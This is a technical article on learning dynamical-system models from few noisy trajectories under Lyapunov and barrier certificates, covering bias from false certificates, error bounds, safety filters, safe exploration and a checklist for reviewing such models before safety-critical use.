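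The false certificate biases the residuals, the differences between measured and predicted velocities, which equal 0.7x plus noise. The noise averages to zero at each state, but 0.7x always points away from the equilibrium and grows with distance. If n readings are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and their velocities have independent errors with standard deviation 0.6, the standard error of the residuals' slope is about 1.04/√n. With five readings it is 0.46, so a slope of 0.7 could be due to chance, but with 50 it is 0.15 and chance is no longer a reasonable explanation.

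If the loss sums the data and penalty terms, enough data can outweigh a hinge penalty with a fixed λ. In the model ẋ = −θx, the penalty shifts θ upwards from −0.2 by λΣz²/Σxᵢ², which shrinks as data accumulate. With λ = 0.1 and penalty points z at ±0.5 and ±1, 50 such readings give θ = −0.185, so the model is correctly unstable. If the loss averages both terms instead, the shift stays at 0.19 however many readings there are.

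### When a false restriction still lowers the error

A false restriction can still be useful because it can reduce an estimate's variance even as it adds bias. Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance, and with few data the variance may be much the larger part. Wallace (1972), in *Weaker Criteria and Tests for Linear Restrictions in Regression*, objects that the standard test of a restriction ignores this trade-off. He proposes testing whether the restricted estimate is closer to the truth on average than the unrestricted one.

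Fixing a coefficient at a value that is wrong by b lowers its mean squared error whenever the unrestricted estimate has a standard error above b. An inequality that excludes the true value by b does so when the standard error is above about 1.19b, assuming normal errors. The table gives the mean squared error of θ for two plants, with velocity errors of 2 and readings spread evenly between −1 and 1. The certificate again has V = x² and α = 1, so it requires θ ≥ 0.5. For the plant ẋ = −0.4x, this bound excludes the true value by only 0.1.

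| Readings | No certificate, either plant | Certificate, plant ẋ = −0.4x | Certificate, plant ẋ = 0.2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.40 | 1.21 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.49 |
| 2,000 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.49 |

A certificate with a slightly excessive decay rate lowers the error until there are about 850 readings. Even the certificate for the unstable plant lowers it up to 17 readings. But that certificate also makes every fitted model stable, so anyone who uses the model to decide whether the plant needs a controller will always get the wrong answer. Strong priors are therefore much easier to defend when α or V is slightly wrong than when the mistake is about whether the plant is stable.

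### More than one resting state

A model class that guarantees global stability is wrong for any plant with several equilibria, because a state that starts at another equilibrium would stay there, as *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) points out.

Khosravi and Smith's four-variable biological system is such a plant. The errors of the two methods that assume stability everywhere persisted as the noise fell from about 3% of the signal to 0.01%, while the regional prior did better. The Gaussian-mixture method's results also varied widely between the 50 repeats at each noise level, since its optimisation can get stuck in poor solutions. The contracting method's results varied little, so they looked reliable although they were consistently wrong.

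Solving the plant's equations gives a second stable state near (0.81, 0.83, 0.96, 0.24), which neither method can represent because both assume global stability. Each method probably also makes another false assumption. The Gaussian-mixture method requires the distance from the equilibrium to always fall. The plant initially moves away from the equilibrium when it starts at (0.45, 0.45, 0, 0), on the edge of the box from which Khosravi and Smith observed convergence. Some neighbouring trajectories also separate there, which the contracting method forbids. Both methods would therefore have some error even in a test confined to the box.

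How much a false assumption of global stability harms a model depends on the plant. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* compares a locally stable network with the globally stable one of Manek and Kolter. On a stiff version of the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, the local model's predicted trajectories had a median relative error of 0.078, against 0.653 for the global model. On a model of two electrical generators, the global model did better, with an error of 0.002 against 0.014 for the local model. The generators are not globally stable either, but a small adjustment to the vector field would make them so, and the global model did not also have to learn the region of attraction. The false prior therefore did little harm on the generators, although this comparison does not test scarce, noisy data.

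A plant that keeps oscillating needs a prior other than a stable equilibrium. Takeishi and Kawahara trained models on a simulated flow past a cylinder, using noisy data from before regular vortices had fully formed. The model with a stable closed orbit reproduced the later oscillation with a slight phase error, while the models with a stable equilibrium or no stability prior failed to reproduce it.

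For a plant with several resting states, the simplest remedy is to fit a separate model around each one, with its own certificate, as Mehrjou and colleagues do. *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* instead uses a single model that does not assume one resting state. Each state variable follows

ẋ = r(x)(g(x, u) − x),

where u is the control input, r is a positive rate and g is a target that always lies inside a chosen box. (The paper writes the same formula with a negative rate.) Each variable moves towards its target, so no trajectory leaves the box. The model rests wherever g(x, u) = x, and this equation can have several solutions, so the engineer need not know their number in advance. With one state variable, a resting state is stable if the slope of g with respect to x is below 1 there.

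This structure encodes a safe set rather than stability. With one state variable, a trajectory that stays in the box must converge, but with two or more the model can oscillate forever.

One test used ẋ = u + x − x³, which has two stable resting states when u is between −0.385 and 0.385. The model was trained on 2,601 simulated trajectories, each only 0.25 time units long, and predicted trajectories up to time 100 with a normalised error of 0.0012. But the method seems to need dense coverage, and the experiments did not examine noisy training data. On a genetic switch with four inputs, leaving out a tenth of the data during validation could remove an entire switching region, which the network then failed to learn. A few recordings may miss a resting state entirely, and the model's structure does not supply it.

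*Multi-CONDOR* (2026) learns robot motions with several goals by training an encoder that maps the robot's state to a reference system with known attractors. The reference system can have unstable resting states between the attractors. A trajectory could in theory get stuck at one, but on a real robot small disturbances usually push the state away. The convergence theorem requires the model to match the reference system, which the training loss encourages but does not guarantee.

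### The right equilibrium with the wrong function, region or rate

A robot that has to go around a wall may need to move away from its target first. A correct demonstration of this motion violates the decrease condition for V = ‖x‖². In *Generating Stable and Collision-Free Policies through Lyapunov Function Learning* (2022), a baseline with a quadratic V failed in exactly the part of a cross-shaped environment where the demonstrations moved away from the target. *Generation of Conservative Dynamical Systems Based on Stiffness Encoding* (2024) notes the same limit in Khansari-Zadeh and Billard's method, which can accurately reproduce only motions that keep getting closer to the target.

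Neumann, Lemme and Steil measured this conflict on 20 handwriting motions in *Neural Learning of Stable Dynamical Systems based on Data-Driven Lyapunov Candidates*. Their violation measure is the average of max(0, ∇V(x)·v) over the recorded states x and velocities v. It is zero if V falls at every recorded state. They fitted the same kind of network with three choices of V.

| V | A-shape: violation | A-shape: path error | J-2 shape: violation | J-2 shape: path error | All 20: violation | All 20: path error |
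|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ‖x‖² | 0.008 | 0.0081 | 0.198 | 0.0298 | 0.0582 | 0.0218 |
| xᵀPx, with P fitted | 0.000 | 0.0053 | 0.147 | 0.0241 | 0.0180 | 0.0177 |
| Neural network | 0.000 | 0.0066 | 0.000 | 0.0079 | 0.0001 | 0.0145 |

The A-shape hardly conflicts with any of the three functions, and even the simplest V gave a small error on it. For the J-2 shape, the neural V reduced the error to about a quarter. But Neumann and colleagues fitted the last two functions to the same motions, which partly explains why those functions had low violations.

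The Lyapunov function may also be valid but the certified region too large. For the plant ẋ = −x + x³ and V = x², the region of attraction ends at |x| = 1. Suppose the engineer has exact velocities for |x| up to 0.8 and wrongly requires that V not rise at |x| = 1.2. The best model of the form −θx + φx³ is then about −0.855x + 0.594x³. At x = 0.8 it returns towards the equilibrium at a speed of 0.38 instead of 0.29, and near the equilibrium it is 15% too slow. The residuals point inwards for |x| below 0.6 and outwards beyond it, so the engineer can detect the false claim about 1.2 from data that stop at 0.8. With a very flexible model, all the error could lie beyond 0.8, where there are no data to reveal it.

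A decay rate that is too fast causes most trouble near the edge of the region of attraction, where V may barely decrease. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* shows that projecting an accurate velocity there adds an error of about αV/‖∇V‖. In the example with α = 1, the projected model moves at a speed of 0.5 at x = 1, where the plant stands still. The remedy in both cases is to refit with a smaller region or a lower α. If refitting clearly reduces the data error, the original requirement was probably too strict.

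### Errors the penalty does not detect

A model can satisfy the certificate at every penalty point and still have a false resting state between them. Take V = x², α = 1, penalty points at ±0.5 and ±1, and the model

f̂(x) = −0.5x + 5x(x² − 0.25)(1 − x²).

The second term is zero at all four points, so the penalty is zero. But the model's trajectories move outwards between x = 0.65 and x = 0.91, and those that start between 0.65 and 1 converge to 0.91 instead of the origin.

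Neumann and colleagues check 100,000 random states after each fit, add the one with the worst violation to the constraints, and refit until a chosen percentage of the states pass. Random checks can still miss a small region. If violations occupy 0.003% of the volume, all 100,000 points miss them about one time in 20. It therefore helps to search locally from the worst points for the largest value of ∇V·f̂ + αV, and to simulate the model from many states to see whether it stops anywhere unexpected.

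Errors in motion along the level sets of V can remain even if the certificate holds everywhere, because the condition does not involve that part of the velocity. Suppose the plant spirals inwards, with its distance from the equilibrium shrinking as e^(−0.1t), and turns at 2 radians per time unit. A model that starts at the same point and has the same decay but turns at 1.8 radians per time unit gives exactly the right value of V = ‖x‖² at all times. If both start at distance 1, then after 10 time units they are each 0.37 from the equilibrium but 0.62 apart. The engineer can find this error by comparing the model's oscillation periods or peak times with those in withheld recordings. A stronger penalty will not fix it, but longer recordings or knowledge of the equations may.

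### Checking the certificate against the data

**Refit over a range of λ.** Plot the data error of the hinge fit against the remaining violation. If the certificate is correct and the model can represent the plant, the true vector field has no violation. The best fit then cannot have a larger data error than the true field at any λ, and the true field's data error is only noise. (This does not work with the linear penalty, which favours excess damping even when the certificate is correct.)

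A sharper test is to measure how far the data error rises above that of the unpenalised fit. With one coefficient and independent errors of variance σ², a correct certificate raises the sum of squared errors by more than 4σ² in only about 2% of data sets. For the unstable plant with 50 readings, the increase is over 20σ². In the earlier example with three readings of ẋ = −x, enforcing the correct certificate doubles the data error from 0.057 to 0.115, but the increase is only about 0.7σ², which is no reason to suspect the certificate. A model with more coefficients can fit more of the noise, so it needs a limit higher than 4σ². For 20 coefficients, about 31σ² is cautious. These figures are approximate for smoothed velocities, because their errors are correlated.

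To check the model, one can split each residual into a component along ∇V and a component along the level set, then average each component, with its sign, over different regions. If the average component along ∇V points towards higher V in a region, the model probably descends too fast there. A pattern in the component along the level set reveals an error that the certificate cannot correct. The errors are also worth comparing with the data density. In the Van der Pol experiment, the local model's errors were larger where trajectories rarely went, whereas the global model had large errors that the data density did not explain.

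An engineer can test V by applying Mehrjou and colleagues' rule for choosing the level c to plant trajectories that were not used to choose V or c. V should fall between successive states inside the set. If the readings are noisy, it is better to compare averages taken at each end of a longer interval. For the reversed Van der Pol oscillator with V = 1.5x² − xy + y², V falls by about 0.5 in half a time unit from (1, 0). Averaging ten readings at each end reduces the error in this difference to about 0.06, which is small enough for a useful test. Neumann and colleagues' violation measure needs similar care, because it counts only positive values and noise alone makes it positive. Passing the test does not prove the certificate, though enough independent trajectories can support a statistical bound.

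**Refitting with a different V** shows whether the model depends on the choice of certificate. For the unstable plant, V = x² with α = 1 gives the model ẋ = −0.5x, whereas V = x⁴ with the same α gives ẋ = −0.25x. For the stable plant ẋ = −x, exact data give the correct model with either function. If two plausible choices of V give clearly different predictions in part of the region, the data do not determine the model there, or at least one certificate conflicts with the data. A new recording from that part is then more useful than a larger λ.

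## What the model can support in safety-critical control

A learned model satisfies a stability certificate because training enforces it, so the certificate is not independent evidence about the plant. For example, the model ẋ = −0.5x, fitted under a false certificate to the unstable plant ẋ = 0.2x, satisfies that certificate at every state. Manek and Kolter's projection network is an extreme case because it is stable before it has received any data.

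Evidence that the plant is stable has to come from whatever justified the Lyapunov function V, such as an energy argument or experiments on the plant. If that evidence is sound, the engineer knew before the fit that the plant returns to rest from the certified region, and the model adds only a prediction of how it returns. Safety-critical uses often go beyond this, for example to a larger region, a new controller or an untried manoeuvre. To show that the plant shares a property of the model in these cases, the engineer needs a bound on the difference between the two.

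### From the model to the plant

Suppose that the model satisfies the decrease condition on a region and that ‖f − f̂‖ ≤ ε at every state in it. On the plant, V then changes at the rate

V̇ = ∇V·f̂ + ∇V·(f − f̂) ≤ −αV + ‖∇V‖ε.

The last term covers the worst case, in which the whole error points towards higher V. With V = ‖x‖² and α = 1, the right-hand side at distance r from the equilibrium is −r² + 2rε, which is negative only for r > 2ε. If ε = 0.05, V decreases everywhere outside a ball of radius 0.1. A plant that starts in the unit ball approaches this smaller ball and cannot leave once inside, but it may come to rest or circulate anywhere within it. If ε = 0.6, the inequality does not guarantee a decrease anywhere in the unit ball, although the plant may well be stable.

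The guarantee is weaker when V is elongated or the decay rate α is small. For V = xᵀQx, the gradient has length at most 2√(qV), where q is the largest eigenvalue of Q, so V is certain to fall only where V > 4qε²/α². The function used for the Van der Pol oscillator is V = 1.5x² − xy + y². If a model satisfies the condition for this V with α = 0.5, and ε = 0.05, then V is certain to fall only outside the ellipse V = 0.072, which extends up to 0.32 from the equilibrium.

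A constant ε overstates the error near the equilibrium if the model and the plant share that equilibrium, since the error there is zero. If the error is at most κ‖x‖, the bound in the first example becomes −(1 − 2κ)r². For κ below ½ this is negative at every distance r > 0, so the plant converges to the equilibrium itself. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) also lets the size of the disturbance depend on the state. The method trains V and a controller together, then verifies the Lyapunov conditions with a search that repeatedly splits the region into smaller pieces. All six test systems were simulated.

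The margin ‖∇V‖ε belongs in the check after training rather than in the training itself. Building it into training is meant to make V decrease along the model's trajectories fast enough to offset the model's error. But making V decrease faster than the data suggest increases that error, so the margin has to grow with it.

### Where an error bound can come from

The number ε is the largest error anywhere in the region. Published comparisons mostly report the average error, which can be small even when the error is large in some unvisited part of the region. Any bound on the largest error therefore needs an assumption about states without data.

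One possible assumption is that the error f − f̂ is smooth, changing by at most M times the distance between two states. Its size at any state is then at most its size at the nearest recorded state plus M times the distance to that state. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) uses this bound to define a trusted domain around the data and keeps the planner inside it. Its illustration uses a linear model of a one-variable system on the interval from −1 to 2, where M is 0.1919 and the resulting ε is 0.1859. In the first example above, an ε of that size would leave a ball of radius 0.37.

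*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) uses smoothness constants and the training error to tighten the Lyapunov conditions. A solver then either proves that these conditions hold over a whole region or finds a counterexample. If the constants are correct, the verified region of attraction is valid for the unknown plant as well as the learned model.

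A small ε is difficult to guarantee from few trajectories because states in the region can be far from the data. For M = 0.5 and a perfect fit at the recorded states, ε = 0.05 requires a recorded state within 0.1 of every state in the region. Comparing volumes shows that covering a unit ball this densely takes at least 100 recorded states in two dimensions and a million in six. If M is estimated from the same recordings and the estimate is too small, the guarantee is false.

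A Gaussian process gives a bound that widens away from the data. It is a statistical model that returns, for every state x and input u, a prediction and a standard deviation σ(x, u). Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, bound the error by βσ(x, u) at all states and inputs at once, with probability 1 − δ. The factor is

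β = B + 4s√(G + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where s describes the noise, G grows with the amount the data can reveal about functions of the assumed kind, and B limits the size and roughness of the unknown part of the dynamics. The engineer has to supply B. A plant with an abrupt change between two recorded states has a large B, and nothing in the data need hint at it.

The formula gives very wide bounds, so Berkenkamp and colleagues set β = 2 in their experiment. The bound then holds with high probability at each state separately, which is a much weaker guarantee than holding at all states at once. If errors at 100 states were independent and the bound held with 95.4% probability at each, it would hold at all of them with a probability of about 1%. Errors at neighbouring states are correlated, so the true probability is higher, but the model does not give its value.

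The third source is withheld data. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) describe how conformal prediction turns withheld trajectories into a bound. The method takes the largest model error along each of n withheld trajectories and sorts these n values from smallest to largest. The value in position ⌈(1 − δ)(n + 1)⌉ bounds the largest error along a new trajectory with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires no smoothness constant, but the new trajectory must come from the same distribution as the withheld ones.

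The formula needs at least 19 withheld trajectories for 95% coverage, and with exactly 19 it selects the largest error. Four trajectories support at most 80%. These probabilities are averages over the possible sets of withheld trajectories. With 19 withheld, there is a 14% chance that the bound covers fewer than 90% of new trajectories.

Measurement noise limits how small this bound can be, because the engineer compares the model with estimated velocities. Fitting a line through 20 readings, with the noise and sampling interval of Mehrjou and colleagues, gives a velocity error of 0.19. The largest of many such errors easily exceeds 0.4, so the engineer would assign even a perfect model an ε above 0.4. With α = 1, V = ‖x‖² would then be guaranteed to decrease only outside a radius of 0.8.

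### Testing the certificate on the plant

An engineer can also test V without the model. After fixing V, the region and the decay rate, the engineer runs the plant from randomly drawn starting states and counts the trajectories along which V does not fall as required. If the probability of a violation were 3%, 100 independent trajectories would all pass with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. If all 100 pass, the violation probability is therefore below 3% with 95% confidence.

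| Trajectories, none with a violation | Violation probability is below |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single violation among 100 trajectories raises the bound from 3.0% to 4.7%. Each trajectory counts once, however many readings it contains. The bound also applies only to starting states drawn in the same way as those in the test. If gusts push an aircraft into states that the test rarely sampled, the bound does not cover them.

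This calculation fails if the engineer chose V because it did well on the same trajectories. If a million candidate functions each have a 10% violation probability and outcomes are independent, each function has a 0.0027% chance of passing all 100 trajectories. About 27 would therefore pass by luck, and a search would find one. A valid bound has to account for the number of functions the search could have returned.

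*Learning Stability Certificates from Data* proves that if V has k adjustable parameters and satisfies the condition with a fixed margin along all n training trajectories, then with high probability the chance that a new trajectory violates the condition is at most on the order of k(log n)³/n. The theorem assumes independent random starting states, exact velocities and trajectories that stay in a bounded set. For V = m(x)ᵀQm(x), where m lists d monomials, the matrix Q has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, but a sharper version of the bound grows roughly in proportion to d.

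The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so it gives no percentage for a particular data set. The experiments instead use fresh trajectories to bound the violation probability. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot recovers from a random shove. With a V trained on 50,000 trajectories and tested on 10,000 more, the median upper bound over 30 repetitions was 1.11%, at 99% confidence. This bound implies that roughly 80 of the 10,000 test trajectories violated the condition. When the test set was instead 5,000 of the original 50,000 trajectories, the bound rose to 1.99%. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) also trains neural certificates directly on trajectories.

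A small violation probability can imply that the certificate's value decreases at almost every state, if trajectories that start close together stay close together. The exceptions lie in a ball around the equilibrium and near the edge of the tested region. But halving the ball's radius requires 16 times as many trajectories with two state variables and 4,096 times as many with six. The theory also does not cover noisy measurements or learning a model and its certificate together.

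### A new controller makes a new system

Recordings from a plant under control describe the plant and its controller together. *Control-Oriented System Identification* writes this closed loop as the composition of the dynamics f(x, u) with a control law u = π(x). A Lyapunov function for the closed loop certifies stability only for that combination of f and π.

Suppose the plant ẋ = x + u is recorded under the controller u = −2x, which gives the closed loop ẋ = −x. Every model ẋ = ax + bu with a = 2b − 1 fits these recordings perfectly, and with that controller V = x² falls at the rate 2x² in all of them. An engineer who relies on one such model, ẋ = 0.5u, might switch to the gentler controller u = −0.5x and expect deviations to shrink at a rate of 0.25. On the plant they grow at a rate of 0.5. A few readings with a deliberately altered input would reveal the mistake, but more recordings under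 the old controller would not.

A control Lyapunov function leaves the controller open. At every state in its region, some allowed input u must satisfy ∇V(x)·f(x, u) ≤ −αV(x). A control barrier function h does the same for the safe set of states with h(x) ≥ 0. Some allowed input must satisfy

∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −γh(x),

where γ > 0 limits how fast the state may approach the edge. On the edge itself, h is zero and the inequality becomes Nagumo's condition.

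A safety filter applies the barrier condition during operation. It changes the input requested by a planner or operator only as much as needed to satisfy the inequality. If the model is linear in u, this is a small quadratic program. A learned model again needs a margin for its error, so the filter requires ∇h·f̂ ≥ −γh + ‖∇h‖ε. For a cart that must stay at x ≥ 0, with the model ẋ = u, h = x, γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the filter allows an approach speed of 0.4 at a distance of 0.5 and stops the approach at a distance of 0.1.

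The error bound has to hold for the states and inputs that occur when the filter is running, and the filter changes which ones occur. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which using a bound from earlier data makes the plant unsafe. The safe set is x ≥ 0, the model is ẋ = u, and the plant is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so the input acts in the opposite direction to the one the model predicts. The recordings use a constant negative input, which always moves the plant away from the edge, and they yield a finite error bound r. At x = 0 the filter then requires u ≥ r, which makes the plant leave the safe set at a speed of at least r, so widening the margin makes it leave faster.

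With a recorded input of −0.1, a time horizon of 1 and starting states uniform between 0 and 1, the 90% error bound is 0.31. A filter with γ = 1 that otherwise keeps the input at −0.1 drives about 21% of the starting states out of the safe set within the horizon, although no recorded trajectory left it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose collecting new trajectories after each change of controller and limiting each change so that the error grows by no more than an amount allowed for in advance.

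A filter requires less of the model than a planner does because it uses only the velocity at the current state. Suppose the velocities at any two states differ by no more than the distance between the states. Ahmadi and El Khadir's bound then limits the trajectory error caused by a velocity error of 0.05 to 0.00025 after 0.005 time units, but to 37 after five time units. The bound is a worst case, and feedback along the way reduces the error, but a plan checked only in the model can be badly wrong.

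### Collecting data without leaving the safe region

Better bounds require more data from the plant, and collecting it can be dangerous. Berkenkamp and colleagues collect data inside the current safe region and use it to enlarge that region. Their method works in discrete time.

1. Start with a given V and a controller that stabilises the plant on some small region.
2. At each point of a grid, compute the highest value that V could take one step later, given the Gaussian process's error bound.
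3. Find the largest c for which this value lies below the present V at every grid point with V ≤ c. A margin covers the states between the points.
4. Among the states and inputs in this set whose next state is sure to stay inside, choose the pair with the most uncertain prediction. Drive the plant there and measure.
5. Refit the Gaussian process, improve the controller and return to step 2. If the new controller's region is smaller, keep the old controller.

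The error bound depends on the input and is wide for untried inputs, so the engineer can certify a new controller from existing data, which the conformal bound does not allow. In theory, the certified region always lies inside the true one with the chosen probability, and it eventually grows about as far as V and the smoothness constants permit.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum with a weak motor, using the controller's estimated future cost as V. The initial model had too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. However, β was fixed at 2 in this test, so the joint guarantee does not apply to the result. The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables.

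*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) replaces the statistical model with a set of dynamics that the engineer considers possible. The method allows an experiment only if every member of that set keeps the state in the safe region. Each measurement rules out the members that contradict it, so more starting states count as safe.

Their two-variable example shows the effect. The system is xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ, and both states must stay between 1 and 3. The diagonal entries of A lie between 1 and 2, and the off-diagonal entries lie between 0 and 1. At first, (1, 1) is the only safe starting state, since any larger value could take the state above 3. The system moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2), which fixes the first row of A at (1, 0) and reduces the second to (a, 2 − a) with one unknown a. Now (2, 1) is safe, because the next state is (2, 2 + a) and a is at most 1. Measuring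 the next state gives a. An engineer who had to choose all experiments in advance could safely use only (1, 1), which would leave a unknown.

For a linear system with n state variables, the method either finds the matrix A with at most n one-step experiments or proves that no safe sequence of experiments exists. It found A after four measurements in all 100 random examples with four variables. The entries of A could be anything from −4 to 4 and each variable had to stay between −1 and 1, so the absolute values of the variables in the first starting state could add up to at most 0.25.

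One-step safety covers only the next state, so the engineer must be able to stop or reset the plant after that step. Ahmadi and colleagues also find starting states that are safe for ever, if all the possible systems are stable. The method extends to nonlinear systems with a limited nonlinear part and to measurement errors with a known bound, but not to Gaussian noise.

### Judging a model by its decisions

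The epidemic example tests a learned model by the policy derived from it. Ahmadi and El Khadir assume that the authorities test a fraction u₁ of men and u₂ of women per unit of time, which removes infections at rates u₁x₁ and u₂x₂. The policy minimises x₁ + x₂, the sum of the two infected fractions after 20 time units, plus 0.4(u₁ + u₂) for the cost of testing. For each learned model, they used a grid search to find the best constant u₁ and u₂, then applied these values to the true equations.

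Without any testing, about 48% of each group would be infected at the end, so the policy from the model without side information, which left 45% of men and 40% of women infected, achieved little. With all three kinds of side information, the figure was 1%. (Ahmadi and El Khadir report 0% for a policy based on the true equations. With the printed cost, that policy would leave about 2%, so the experiment probably used a smaller weight for testing.)

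This is stronger evidence than a plot of the vector field because it measures the consequence that matters. However, the recordings contain no testing, so only the uncontrolled dynamics were learned from them, and the effect of testing on the epidemic was assumed. If testing also changed people's behaviour, the policy would rely on a part of the model for which there are no data. The example covers only one data set and a simulated plant.

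### Verified certificates and real machines

*Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) notes that learned certificates contain errors that can invalidate the guarantee, so they require separate formal verification. Its method searches for states that violate the Lyapunov or barrier conditions and retrains on them.

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) computes sets that contain every trajectory the controlled vehicle could follow. For a planar quadcopter, this took about two minutes with the analytical equations and one minute with a neural network model. A real wheeled robot stayed within its computed set. But the neural network had learned from transitions generated by the analytical model, so verifying it does not test a model learned from noisy recordings.

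*Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (Hirano and Tsukamoto, 2026) comes closer to covering the whole chain. Its method learns a model that is linear in transformed states, bounds the model's error with held-out data, and uses that bound to calculate how far the controlled system can stray from its planned path. Errors from successive steps accumulate while the feedback shrinks them. If V weights all directions equally and the feedback shrinks the deviation by a tenth at each step, errors of q per step can add up to a deviation of 10q. As printed, the paper's condition for the simpler of its two controllers applies the factor of 0.9 to the squared deviation, which raises the total to about 19.5q.

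For the statistical bound to cover 100 steps with 95% probability, the bound for each step must hold with 99.95% probability, which requires at least 1,999 withheld error measurements. Hirano and Tsukamoto tested the method on a real flapping-wing drone. Their controller chose target positions, and an ordinary onboard controller followed them.

The safety guarantee for the barrier filter in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) requires a static environment, an accurate model, full state measurement, a learned barrier that satisfies the barrier condition, and a filter that never has to relax that condition. In a hardware test, the barrier value briefly became negative, meaning the robot had left its certified set. A physical safety margin prevented a collision while the filter returned the robot to that set. The learned barrier has not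 yet been formally verified.

In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a four-legged robot crossed a slanted, slippery ramp on a course one metre wide. A filter that ignored disturbances repeatedly let the robot slide out of the safe set. A filter that used disturbance data from 5,000 steps on the same course succeeded in four of five runs. That is a clear improvement, but with one failure in five runs, the failure probability could still be as high as 66% at 95% confidence.

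*Winning a Won Game* (2026) examines which property to certify. In its task, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables had to jump a gap. With a filter that only required it to reach the far side safely, the robot often got there but could still fall on landing, because the filter did not require it to stay safe after arrival. Adding that requirement gave a significantly higher success rate over 1,000 simulated episodes, and the real robot completed the jump with the resulting filter.

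None of these experiments relied on the certificate of a Lyapunov-regularised model learned from a few noisy trajectories to keep a machine safe. The closest hardware evidence for such models comes from the quadrotor flights, which measured tracking and crashes but did not certify the real vehicle.

### What a reviewer should ask for

Before anyone uses such a model to plan or filter control actions, a reviewer can ask for the following.

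1. A statement of the task. It should name the states and inputs that the model must cover, the property to certify (including what happens after the goal is reached) and the consequences of a failure.
2. The origin of V, its region and α. If they came from the fitted model or from the same recordings, the reviewer should treat them as part of the model and look for other evidence that the plant is stable.
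3. A proof or a dense search showing that the model satisfies the condition between the training points too.
4. A number for ε over all those states and inputs, with the assumption behind it and a reason to believe that assumption. The reviewer should put ε into the inequality for V̇ and check that the remaining ball, or the remaining distance to an obstacle, is acceptable.
5. Test trajectories that played no part in choosing V, α, λ or the model, recorded under the controller that will be in use. The report should give the number of trajectories, how the engineer chose the starting states, and every violation.
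6. A trial of the decisions. Apply the planned inputs or the filter to several different models that fit the recordings about equally well, including some fitted without the certificate. If a plan is safe in only some of them, the engineer needs data from the states where they disagree.
7. The filter's behaviour when no allowed input satisfies the condition. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), for example, the filter never exceeds the actuator limits but may relax the learned barrier conditions. An engineer should log every relaxation and treat it as time without a guarantee.
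8. A monitor and a fallback. The monitor compares predicted with measured motion and hands over to a backup controller when the error exceeds ε. The backup's safety must not depend on the learned model. *LBA-CBF* (2026) uses recent prediction errors in a more gradual way, to decide which of several candidate models the filter must currently guard against.
9. A list of changes that end the approval, such as a new controller, a different payload or a worn actuator.

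A model fitted to a few noisy trajectories will usually fail the fourth or fifth item on the list. After four test trajectories without a violation, the violation probability could still be 53%, and meeting the other items does not make up for that. The engineer can still use the model to propose plans and choose the next experiment, as long as something independent of it, such as a tested backup controller or a mechanical stop, can keep the plant safe when the model is wrong.
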